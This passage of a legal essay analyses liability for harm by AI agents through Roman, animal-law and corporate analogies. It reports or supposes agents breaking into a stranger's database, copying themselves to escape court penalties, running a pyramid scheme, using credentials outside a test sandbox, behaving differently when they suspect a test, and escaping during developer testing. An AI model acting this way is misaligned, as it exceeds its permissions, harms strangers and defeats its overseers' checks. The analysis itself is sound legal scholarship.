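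Lemley and Casey accept that punishing a robot might make its victim feel better, but they call it socially wasteful and compare it to kicking a puppy that cannot understand why it is being hurt. This criticism is hard to answer if the victim destroys a $60,000 robot to relieve feelings that an apology from its owner would have relieved as well. It is weaker if the victim keeps or sells the robot.

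Mulligan also faces the valuation problem. If a robot was unique, or much more expensive than the harm it did, she would consider a milder response, such as examining its code or erasing some of its memory. She also mentions letting the owner pay the robot's value, as owners did with deodands. That payment would not help the database company if it was based on a $500 instance.

Her argument works best for a single robot that has gone wrong on its own. As she says, when many similar devices make the same mistake, people tend to blame the company that made them. Because AI agents can be copied, surrendering one is therefore less likely to satisfy the victim, as well as less likely to compensate them. The software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a published article might want it gone, but would get little comfort from the deletion of one instance while thousands of others ran on the same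 weights. A public correction and an apology from the operator would probably mean more. The database company, as a business, mostly wants compensation.

### Seizing an agent that has no owner

The case for taking the agent is strongest when there is nobody else to pursue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then does harm. They would let a court seize the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software, much as a court can arrest a ship in port when its owner is out of reach.

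The funds are the useful part for the victim. If the agent does $80,000 of damage and has $30,000 in its account, the victim can recover $30,000. No innocent owner loses anything, which removes one of the main objections to surrender. Leibo and colleagues would give such an agent limited legal personality so that the court has a defendant. This may not be necessary, since a court could in principle seize the account itself.

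Arresting an agent's software differs from arresting a ship, because a ship is valuable and cannot copy itself to escape. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent facing a penalty might copy itself and obtain new credentials, which they compare to setting up a "phoenix company" to carry on an old company's business without its debts. If an agent did this, the court would hold a file of little value while the agent kept operating elsewhere.

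They would solve this by requiring certain agents to have a registered title, which would represent the right to do business. An agent could not copy its title, and a court could take it away. Model providers would check an agent's credentials, and whether it was under any penalty, before letting it use their models. Registration might also require a deposit that the agent would forfeit if it broke the rules.

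This would restore some of the scarcity that made ships worth arresting, but a court might not be able to sell the title to pay the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest making an agent's identity non-transferable, so that a bad agent cannot buy a clean one. If the title is non-transferable too, taking it away would help to stop the agent, but compensation would have to come from the deposit or the agent's other funds.

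The system would also be least effective where it is most needed, against abandoned agents running on downloaded weights. These agents do not depend on a model provider that could check who holds title to them. They still have to pay for computing power, so hosting companies and payment services might be better able to stop them. Those companies would also be the most likely to know where the agents' money is.

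## Limiting liability to the fund an AI agent holds

The money an agent controls is usually worth more to a victim than the agent's software. A digital peculium is a fund that an owner sets aside for an AI agent. People with claims over what the agent did can collect from the fund, but not from the rest of the owner's property. In the purchasing-agent case, the fund would be the $200,000 in the agent's account.

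### From Roman slaves to registered software

Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, proposed such a fund in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), when the obvious examples of agents were share-trading programs and software that places last-second bids on eBay. Katz asks what should happen if a programming error makes an agent vastly overpay. The sellers will want the inflated price, and the owner will reply that the sellers should have realised something was wrong.

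The members of an exchange can settle such questions in advance by all signing the same agreement. Katz objects that this excludes everyone who has not joined. He would instead let owners register their agents publicly. A registered agent's owner would get limited liability in return for providing a ring-fenced fund, backed by an insurer or another financial institution. The register would show the agent's owner, the size of its fund, and how much of the fund was already committed to other deals. An owner who did not register would probably be liable for everything the agent did.

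Suppose the purchasing agent's fund is $200,000 and its open orders have committed $120,000. A supplier that receives an order for $350,000 of stock can see from the register, which Roman traders had no equivalent of, that only $80,000 is free. It can ship that much on credit and ask for cash or the firm's own guarantee before sending the rest. The register would release the committed money once both sides had said they were satisfied or the time limit for claims had passed.

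Katz also expects the fund to become cheaper to maintain. The insurer would first require a deposit of the full amount, then replace part of the deposit with insurance coverage, charged at an annual fee, as it learned how risky the agent was.

The name "digital peculium" comes from the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who developed the idea for robots in 2013. In 2018, Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* compared it with possible rules for a self-driving taxi. Izumo sees two advantages: a robot could have a fund without being a legal person, and lawmakers could reuse the detailed Roman rules without upsetting the existing legal system.

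If the robot is not a person, however, its fund presumably still belongs to the owner. Unless the law protects the fund from the owner's other creditors, as Katz proposes, they could claim a share of it if the owner went bankrupt, as they probably could with a Roman peculium.

### Six Roman actions matched to AI

The peculium gets most of the attention, but Heine and Quintavalla find a modern use for all six of the Roman actions against masters:

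| Roman action | Suggested use for AI |
|---|---|
| Shop manager; ship's captain | The owner owes the full amount, but only for tasks the AI is supposed to perform in the owner's business |
| By order | Liability attaches to a specific function, so different kinds of AI can have different rules |
| The fund | The owner of an AI that makes its own contracts owes no more than an amount fixed beforehand |
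| Benefit received | If a person and an AI worked together and nobody can tell which of them went wrong, the owner who profited pays |
| Distribution | The owners of AIs that collude on prices pay into a pool, which a court divides among the victims |

The fund is the closest match because the Roman version also let an owner allow deals he had not foreseen. The suggested use of the action on benefits works less well, because that action reached only what the owner had gained, which could be less than the harm. Suppose two airlines' booking agents learn to keep fares high. The airlines gain $5 million, while passengers lose $7 million because some pay more and others cannot afford to travel. Under the Roman measure, the passengers would recover $5 million. The airlines would have to return only their gains, and only if they were caught, so they would have little reason to stop their agents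 from colluding.

The last match is the loosest. The Roman action divided one slave's existing stock and did not make several masters build a fund together.

Heine and Quintavalla add that liability insurance could accompany the fund and compensate people for harm that arises outside a contract. They therefore do not rely on the fund alone to protect someone like the database company.

### The supplier can check the fund

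Limiting liability makes it safer to delegate to an agent. A firm with $3,000,000 that gives an agent free use of its credit could lose the full $3,000,000 in one night of bad orders. If the firm's liability is limited to a $200,000 fund, it knows it cannot lose more than that on the agent's contracts, so it can let the agent work without approving each order.

The supplier can protect itself too. Suppose the agent orders $500,000 of stock, far more than the firm can sell. Without a fund, the two sides would dispute whether the firm had authorised so large an order, which the supplier could not easily have known. If there is a public fund, the supplier only has to check its size. If it still ships everything on credit, it collects the $200,000 in the fund and loses the other $300,000, less whatever it can recover by taking back the stock. The supplier chose to take that risk and could have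 charged more to cover it.

However, the fund also hinders large orders that the firm wants. Before a busy season, the firm would have to add money to the fund or guarantee some orders itself.

### The database company cannot

The database company never dealt with the agent, so a public register would not have helped it. If the limit applied to its claim, the company would still bear $800,000 of its loss.

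A digital peculium that limited liability for harm outside a contract would go further than the Roman one, which limited only what masters owed on contracts. Katz is also writing about contracts, and would make exceptions even there for fraud and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone.

If both incidents happened, the supplier and the database company would compete for the same $200,000:

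| How the law divides the fund | Supplier (owed $500,000) | Database company (owed $1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier gets judgment first and takes everything | $200,000 | $0 |
| In proportion to the claims | $66,667 | $133,333 |
| The register has reserved the fund for the supplier | $200,000 | $0 |

Reserving an agent's money for its open orders makes trade safer, but it could leave nothing for strangers the agent harms. The law would need to give strangers' claims priority or require a separate fund for them.

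If the firm could set the size of the fund, it would also choose the wrong amount. It would put in just enough to satisfy its suppliers, who can refuse to trade with it. If its agent always paid in advance, suppliers would require almost no fund, however much damage the agent could do on other people's networks.

Whether a limited fund is bad for the database company also depends on what it would replace. Since a careful firm would probably owe it nothing in negligence, a fund that paid without proof of carelessness could be an improvement. Assuming the firm can pay in full, the company would receive:

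| Rule | Firm was careful | Firm was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence only, no limit | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Fund only, no proof of carelessness needed | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Fund, plus full liability for carelessness | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The third rule is at least as good for the victim as either of the others.

### Companies run by AI agents

Several proposals would give the fund to a legal entity similar to a company. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they caused. The European Union has not adopted the idea, and Izumo thought it premature. Making a robot liable does not help its victims unless somebody also gives it money or insurance.

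In May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each company would be liable with its own assets for harm its agents caused, and would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the legal scholars behind the A-corp, supports the idea but criticises the bill for not requiring a register or disclosure of who owns these companies. Victims can claim a company's assets only if they can tell that its agent caused the harm.

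Arbel and colleagues would require an A-corp to disclose its human owners, and would require its agents to present a digital credential whenever they transact. The credential could carry limits that the other side can check, such as a maximum order of $10,000. In the purchasing-agent case, this would be better than a fund because an order above the maximum would fail at once, like a card payment over the cardholder's limit.

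Arbel and colleagues accept that such checks do not protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an AI drives. They would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public. The pedestrian would then know whom to sue, but the company may still have too little money to pay.

Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability as the default, partly because it would encourage owners to use the A-corp. They also argue that making owners pay does not deter harm that they could not practicably have prevented, and that existing law would already hold liable many owners who could have prevented the harm. But an owner who cannot make an agent safer can still stop using it, and limited liability weakens the incentive to do so. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

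Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a voluntary register with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent an identifying number. The next level adds legal protections, and the highest also requires a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay if the person who owes the money does not. Werbach would use limited liability to attract owners and let courts remove it from owners who abuse it. Of these provisions, the bond would help the database company most, but an owner whose agent deals mainly with strangers has the least commercial reason to buy one.

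An article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) points out that companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through people. A court can question or punish a company's director, or have him replaced. If an AI agent makes all the decisions, the company may still have money, but there may be nobody to question about what went wrong.

### The Delaware proposal

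Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies. A draft bill from June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage. Its main terms are:

| Subject | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | One "member", which cannot itself be an AIC |
| Required capital | Assets must exceed liabilities by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and the AIC must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets |
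| Records | The agent must document every action in a signed record |
| Payments to the owner | Allowed only if the AIC still has the required capital afterwards |
| Loss of the owner's protection | The AIC was underfunded when it did the act, or the owner used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or the owner let it do business outside its stated purpose |
| Insurance | Optional |
| Trial period | 30 months for the whole programme, and up to 24 months for each test |

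Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, the company leading work on the AIC with the state, made the case for it in July (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). They argue that banning AI-run businesses would not work, and they expect such businesses to move offshore or to anonymous networks that no court can reach if the United States offers them no accountable legal form.

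The state also has a financial interest. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, reports that company taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue, and that the Secretary of State has described a new kind of company as a benefit to that revenue.

For contracts, the draft protects creditors better than Roman law did, because an AIC could not pay its owner if that would leave it underfunded. AICs in the trial could deal only with companies and other organisations, and would have to tell them about the owner's protection first. But the required disclosures do not include how much capital the AIC has, so a supplier would know that there was a limit but might not know what it was. The committee running the trial could correct this by requiring further disclosures.

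Strangers would receive no disclosure. An applicant must describe the risks to the public, and the AIC may conduct its test only with organisations that deal with it. But an agent that is supposed to deal only with suppliers can still break into a stranger's database.

In *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”*, Jenkins (2026) reports that Ann Lipton, who writes for a business law blog, questions whether the artificial intelligence company would give owners the intended protection. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

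The draft's wording casts some doubt on the owner's protection. Under the draft, the owner does not owe the AIC's debts but must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately funded, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC has $200,000, no debts and a required minimum of $100,000, and then owes the database company $1,000,000. It now needs at least $1,100,000 in assets. Read literally, the draft would make the owner add $900,000, and the database company could recover its whole loss. A court might instead decide that the duty to add capital cannot override the owner's protection. The legislature ought to settle this before anyone relies on the limit.

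The owner also remains liable for its own conduct. If the firm carelessly gave the agent access to outside networks, the database company could still sue the firm for negligence.

An AIC would offer owners limited liability on stricter terms than an ordinary limited liability company, which usually needs no minimum capital. As a further incentive, the committee could exempt participants from some Delaware regulations. No AIC exists yet, and state representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027.

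### How a limit weakens the reason to be careful

Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it. Suppose the firm can spend $10,000 a year on a system that stops its agent from reaching most outside networks, and this cuts the annual chance of $1,000,000 in harm from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces expected annual harm from $20,000 to $5,000, which is $5,000 more than it costs.

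Under strict liability with a limit of $200,000, the firm's expected payments fall from $4,000 to $1,000. The safeguard saves it only $3,000, so it does not buy the safeguard. The result changes as the limit rises:

| Limit on liability | What the safeguard saves the firm each year | Does the firm buy it for $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $3,000 | No |
| $500,000 | $7,500 | No |
| About $667,000 | $10,000 | It makes no difference |
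| $800,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| No limit | $15,000 | Yes |

In general, a safeguard that costs C and reduces the chance of harm by d is worth buying if d × H is greater than C, where H is the harm. The firm will buy it only if d × L is greater than C, where L is the lower of the harm and the limit. Here L would have to exceed $10,000 ÷ 0.015, or about $667,000. The limit discourages equally effective safeguards that cost between $3,000 and $15,000, but the firm would still buy one for $2,500.

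The threshold is lower under negligence. If a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, a firm that buys it owes nothing even when an accident happens, so buying it removes the firm's entire 2 per cent chance of paying up to the limit. The firm therefore buys the safeguard once the limit exceeds $500,000. A $200,000 limit is too low to make the firm buy it under either rule.

A firm with only $200,000 would make the same choice even without a legal limit on its liability. Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, and a cap extends it to firms that could have paid in full.

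Arbel and colleagues hope that the AI systems running an A-corp will themselves be careful, because they need its money to pursue their goals. But by the same calculation, an AI manager that values only the $200,000 it controls would turn down the safeguard.

### Minimum capital

Delaware's draft would require an AIC to hold capital but leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State. In the example, if liability were limited to the AIC's capital, the firm would buy the safeguard only if that capital exceeded about $667,000. The AIC would need $1,000,000 to compensate the database company in full.

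Cash is an expensive way to achieve this. If holding money in reserve costs the firm 5 per cent a year in lost profit, a $667,000 fund costs it about $33,000 a year. The safeguard saves society only $5,000 a year after its own cost. A bond or an insurance policy would tie up less money.

A single minimum for all agents would also be too high for some and too low for others. An agent that orders paper clips through one supplier's website can do little harm to strangers, while one with the same budget and access to the open internet can do far more. It would make more sense to base the minimum on what an agent can reach than on how much it spends, much as tonnage is a better basis than value for a shipowner's limit.

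Owners could also divide their agents among several companies. Suppose a firm has five agents and the minimum for each company is $100,000. If the firm puts each agent in its own AIC, it has to provide $500,000 in total, but the victim of any one agent can normally reach only $100,000. If a single AIC held all five agents and the same $500,000, that victim could reach the full amount.

### Compulsory insurance

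Insurance can cover a large loss without requiring the firm to keep that much money idle. If the law made the firm buy $1,000,000 of cover for harm to strangers, the database company would recover its whole loss even if the firm had little money.

Whether insurance also makes the firm careful depends on what the insurer can check. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium would be $20,000 without the safeguard and $5,000 with it. If the insurer can confirm the safeguard is working, it will offer the lower premium, and the firm will spend $10,000 on the safeguard to save $15,000 on insurance. If the insurer cannot confirm this, it will charge firms with and without the safeguard the same premium, and the firm will save nothing by being careful. Signed activity records like those Delaware proposes could help insurers check. Werbach also expects registration to provide the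 information an insurance market needs.

Delaware's draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. Optional insurance would not work for harm to strangers. A firm with a $200,000 limit on its liability expects to pay $4,000 a year for accidents, so it would have no reason to pay $20,000 for full cover.

A legal duty to insure is useful only if insurers sell the cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Some specialist insurers sell separate policies for AI errors, but a policy that covers a customer's claim that an AI system performed badly may not cover a claim by a stranger whose database the system corrupted.

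If insurance were compulsory but scarce, insurers would in effect decide which agents firms could use. That would be helpful if insurers refused agents that had broken into networks during testing, but less helpful if they refused harmless new agents only because there were no accident records for calculating a premium.

### Lifting the limit

The law could also keep a small fund for careful owners and make careless ones pay in full. Suppose the firm loses its $200,000 limit if it does not buy the safeguard:

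| | Cost of safeguard | Expected payments to victims | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the safeguard and keeps the limit | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Firm goes without and loses the limit | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The firm now buys the safeguard, although the fund is no larger than before. This works only if the firm has enough other property to lose. If it has less than $550,000 in total, going without the safeguard is still cheaper, because a 2 per cent chance of losing everything costs it, on average, less than $11,000 a year.

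Delaware's draft would lift the limit if the AIC was underfunded at the time. This stops an owner from running a dangerous agent through an empty company. But an owner who provides exactly the required capital still has limited liability, so the rule can only be as good as the minimum capital requirement.

The draft also removes the protection from owners who wilfully used the AIC to break the law, and it counts owners as acting wilfully if they should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. That is broader than the Roman rule on slaves, which required knowledge of the particular act. The database company would still have to show that the firm had used the AIC to break the law, which would be difficult if the agent had gone into the database on its own while looking for cheaper stock.

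### Catastrophic harm

All of these remedies become much weaker when the possible harm is greater than anyone can pay. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $50,000 a year, but it would save an owner whose liability is capped at $1 million only $5 a year in expected liability.

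Removing the limit would not be enough to make most owners buy the safeguard. If a company with $500 million were liable for everything it had, the safeguard would be worth $2,500 to it. Only a company with more than $4 billion would buy the safeguard to protect its own money. Some AI developers are worth far more than that, which is a reason not to let a deployer's fund limit what victims can claim from a developer whose carelessness contributed to the disaster.

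Currier (2026), in *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths*, cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI supports a bill limiting liability for mass deaths or financial disasters that AI makes possible. Such a limit would give the companies best able to pay for these disasters less incentive to prevent them.

Insurance has difficulty with these risks too. It works best when only a few customers have accidents in any one year. But if 5,000 firms run agents on the same model, one faulty update could affect all of them at once. If each firm had $1 million of cover, insurers would face claims of up to $5 billion. They would have to hold enough money to pay these claims, refuse to cover some of the firms, or ask a government to share the loss.

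For harm on this scale, controlling which agents operate matters more than the size of the fund. When Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he replied "fair enough" and said he did not think a company would do that. The draft provides a better safeguard by letting a committee reject such an application. The draft also requires applicants to swear that they can shut their agent down, and lets an official suspend a test immediately. These powers could prevent a disaster that no fund could pay for, if someone notices the danger before the agent causes the harm.

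## Liability for an AI agent's known dangerous tendencies

A fund limits what an owner pays, however dangerous the agent is, but English animal law has no such limit. The keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable from the start, and the keeper of any other animal becomes strictly liable once he knows of its dangerous tendency. If the same rules covered the purchasing agent, a careful firm would owe the database company either the whole $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on how the law classified the agent and what the firm knew about it.

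### Wild or domestic?

In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) imagines a farmer whose pet wolf escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer has to pay even if the wolf had always been tame. If the pet were a Chihuahua, the neighbour might have to show that it had been violent before. Scherer suggests applying the wolf rule to particularly risky AI systems, such as autonomous weapons, and the Chihuahua rule to systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record.

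A purchasing agent is harder to classify. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, a species counts as dangerous only if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands. By that test, a widely used agent would count as domestic and so not dangerous. But common use is weaker evidence of safety for software than for animals, because cattle were bred for docility over thousands of years, while an agent can become common within months of its release, before anyone knows much about how it behaves.

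An agent also differs from a wolf because its power to do harm varies with its permissions. It therefore makes more sense to classify a model together with its permissions than on its own.

American courts faced a similar choice when cars were new. *Just Strict Liability* (Tilley, 2022) recounts that injured people asked judges to class cars with ferocious animals and dynamite. The judges refused, because a driver controlled the car. A Georgia court said in 1907 that the thing to fear was "the ferocity of those who drive them". That reasoning supports classing an agent that acts without approval with the animals and dynamite, since nobody controls it when it places an order.

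### Adapting the Animals Act

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes a new law on AI agents based on the Animals Act. Krook is mainly concerned with crime. In one example, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent hires people through freelance websites and sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people the agent hired may not have known what they were helping to build.

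Under the proposal, the user would be the agent's "keeper". A user who knew that the agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable for the resulting harm, without further proof of fault. Krook's examples of dangerous agents include those with known criminal features, those without safeguards, and open models that nobody has red-teamed, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave.

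Krook's version merges the Act's rule for species such as bears, under which the keeper's knowledge is irrelevant, with its rule for other animals. A small firm that downloads an untested open model without understanding the risk would have to pay under the rule for bears, but could plead ignorance under Krook's version.

Krook also worries that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before. If its misbehaviour is random and sporadic, the user has no warning. Suppose an agent wrongs a stranger once in every 10,000 tasks, and a firm gives it 2,000 tasks a year. About 82 per cent of such firms would see no incidents in the first year. But if 5,000 firms use the same model, their agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and cause about 1,000 incidents. The developer would have plenty of warning if its customers reported these incidents. Sporadic misbehaviour is therefore a much more serious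 problem for a rule based on the user's knowledge than for one based on the developer's.

Under the Animals Act, an owner and a possessor can both be keepers of the same animal. A version for AI could treat both the developer, which owns the weights, and the firm, which runs the instance, as keepers and judge each by what it knew. The Act also counts an employee's knowledge as the keeper's, so under the AI version the firm could not claim ignorance if the employee supervising the agent had seen it try passwords it had no permission to use.

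One condition in the Act would work badly for AI agents. The keeper of an animal of an ordinary species is liable only if the dangerous characteristic is abnormal in the species or normal only in particular circumstances. If every instance of a model tends to get round security barriers, a firm that chose the model could argue, like the keeper of a fierce breed of dog, that it is not liable because the behaviour is normal. If the agent breaks through barriers only when they block its task, the victim's claim might still succeed under the words about particular circumstances, as a claim did when frightened horses ran onto a road. A legislature would do better to leave the condition out.

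### Test results as notice

Unlike most dog owners, AI developers run experiments to measure how often their products behave dangerously, and they publish the results. Help Net Security reported one set of results in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic had tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

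A keeper who knew the 39 per cent figure could hardly deny knowing of the tendency. The lower figure is more difficult, because animal law has no threshold expressed as a rate. How often the agent meets a similar opportunity matters a great deal. If real opportunities were like the test scenarios and independent of one another, the chance of at least one such act would be:

| Number of opportunities | At 39 per cent | At 3.1 per cent |
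|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 96% |

A developer with thousands of customers should therefore expect incidents even at the lower rate, while a firm that seldom gives its agent such an opportunity might reasonably expect none. The figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, since Anthropic had weakened the sandbox. They are still useful to a firm whose own barriers may be faulty, because they show what the models do in that situation.

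The known tendency must also match the harm. In *Glanville v Sutton*, knowing that a horse bit other horses did not count as knowing that it would bite people. Using credentials from outside a sandbox, as in the test, is close to what the purchasing agent did when it got into another company's database. It is much less like ordering too much stock, so the test result would not help to show that the firm knew the agent might over-order.

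Anthropic knows the results of its own tests. A small firm that deploys the model may never have read them, and under the traditional scienter rule it would not be treated as knowing about them if it hadn't. If publication instead put everyone on notice, firms would be strictly liable for harm from a tendency reported in a figure deep in a technical document that few of their employees could interpret.

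Ulpian held that a shopkeeper's notice in plain letters outside the shop bound even customers who could not read it. As a compromise, a similar rule could treat a deployer as warned if the developer described the danger in plain words on the screen where the deployer sets the agent's permissions. The warning should not free the developer from liability, though, because developers would then warn about everything and leave their customers to pay for the harm.

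### Other copies and later versions

Instances that run on the same weights have much more in common than dogs do. If one instance breaks into a database, that is evidence about all the others, especially those with similar instructions and permissions. When a dog bites a postman, by contrast, the keepers of other dogs learn nothing about their own.

The other firms cannot act on the evidence until they hear about it. Suppose an agent at one firm damages a stranger's database on 1 March. The developer finds out on 10 March and warns all its customers on 20 March. If each keeper is strictly liable only for what it knew, later accidents at other firms would have these results:

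| Date of the later accident | Developer | Firm running the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Not strictly liable | Not strictly liable |
| 15 March | Strictly liable | Not strictly liable |
| 25 March | Strictly liable | Strictly liable |

The developer has a reason to send the warning quickly. The warning does not end the developer's liability, but firms that receive it can restrict their agents, so the developer has fewer accidents to pay for.

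It is less clear whether an incident with one company's model puts other developers on notice. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026 to restrain their development of advanced AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving several companies' models, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These models have different weights, so an incident with one is weak evidence of how often another will misbehave. But the owners of the frightened horses were liable because they knew how horses in general behave, and if agents from several developers misbehave in similar ways, every developer likewise has reason to suspect its own.

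An update should be able to clear a model's record of dangerous behaviour, but only for the habit that the developer has retested. The rabbis let a forewarned ox clear its record if it went three days without goring or if children could play with it safely. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent suggests that a new version can be much safer than an old one, but an update may also introduce a new habit that nobody has looked for.

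Three clean trials would prove very little, because a model that misbehaves in 3.1 per cent of scenarios has a 91 per cent chance of passing all three. As a rule of thumb, if a model passes *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 clean trials.

Even that assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Help Net Security also reported that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The rabbis' use of children to test an ox did not raise this problem. Developers should therefore back up their test results with records of what their agents do in use.

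### The incentive not to test

A rule that holds people liable only for dangers they know about gives them a reason not to look for them. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the purchasing agent tends to break into other companies' systems, and that an agent with that tendency has a one-in-five chance each year of doing $1,000,000 of damage. The expected damage is then $20,000 a year.

For $5,000 the firm can run a test that would reveal the tendency, and for another $50,000 it can remove the danger by rebuilding the agent's network access. Because it would need the repair only one time in ten, testing costs an average of $10,000, including the repair. That is half the damage it would prevent in the first year. Under different rules, the firm's own costs for that year would be:

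| Rule | Firm does not test | Firm tests and makes any necessary repair |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew | $0 | $10,000 |
| Liable if it knew or should have known | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Liable only if it knew, but fined $50,000 for not testing, with a one-in-four chance of being caught | $12,500 | $10,000 |

Not testing is cheaper only under the first rule. Large developers have other reasons to test their models, such as satisfying customers and finding faults before rivals do, so the greater danger may be that these developers keep vaguer records or publish less.

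A legislature could respond by barring victims from using a developer's test results in court. Developers could then test without fear, but victims would lose some of their best evidence. The other remedies keep that evidence available and make it expensive for developers not to know their agents' dangerous tendencies.

One option is a direct duty to test. *Mapping AI Policy*, from the Institute for Law and AI, describes two state laws that are steps toward such a duty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. The reports can alert other developers and users. But a duty to report incidents does not require developers to look for dangers beforehand, and the laws' requirements for large developers do not cover a firm that only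 deploys a purchasing agent.

Another option is to hold keepers liable for dangerous tendencies they should have known about. This resembles negligence, and liability would depend on how much investigation a court expects. A court could reasonably expect a developer to run thousands of trials, while a small firm might only have to read the developer's warning and try the agent on harmless tasks first.

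Industry practice would influence these expectations. Krook discusses the English *Bolam* rule, under which a professional is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts. The rule would favour a developer that tests as thoroughly as its competitors, even if none of them tests enough. But the accepted practice must withstand logical scrutiny, so developers cannot avoid liability for ignoring an obvious danger just because the rest of the industry ignores it too.

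The last remedy is to classify agents by type and make keepers of the riskier types strictly liable whatever they knew, so that they gain nothing by staying ignorant. Scherer's idea of a proven safety record could give developers even more reason to test, since good results would reduce their liability. The law could treat every agent with passwords and broad internet access as wild until its developer had shown in independent tests that it rarely misused them. But the first victim of an agent that had passed would have to prove carelessness, so a poor test would protect the developer at the victim's expense.

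### Novel failures and foreseeable harms

A defendant who did not know of any dangerous tendency may still be liable in negligence if the harm was foreseeable. AI developers will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen the strange series of steps by which an agent caused the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American law from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this should not excuse them. It contends that developers put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making AI systems understandable and predictable, and should therefore bear more of the risk.

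This argument is stronger for loan assessment, where a bank can often use a simple formula that its staff understand, than for general-purpose agents, where the developer may have no equally capable transparent design. The developer can still choose whether to release the agent and what permissions to give it, so the lack of a better design does not make the harm unforeseeable.

It is more useful to distinguish the kind of harm from the way it happens. Anyone who gives an agent passwords and internet access can foresee that it might enter a system without permission and damage it. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the purchasing agent would look for a competitor's prices, find an old password in a shared file and corrupt a database while copying it. The more generally a court describes the harm, the easier it is to foresee, and a description as broad as "the agent might do something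 bad" would make every harm foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement pointless.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* would therefore relax the requirement at only one stage of a negligence claim. Courts would use broad rules, favourable to victims, to decide whether a developer owed a duty of care. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote from that carelessness. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the database company. Even if courts extended it, the company would lose against a developer that had taken reasonable care.

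### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment and lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

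In the terms of the old rules, the state accuses OpenAI of knowing that its ox gored and keeping it behind a bad fence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. Which of the two it did would matter a great deal under the scienter rule, because ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI knew, while missing them would be at most careless.

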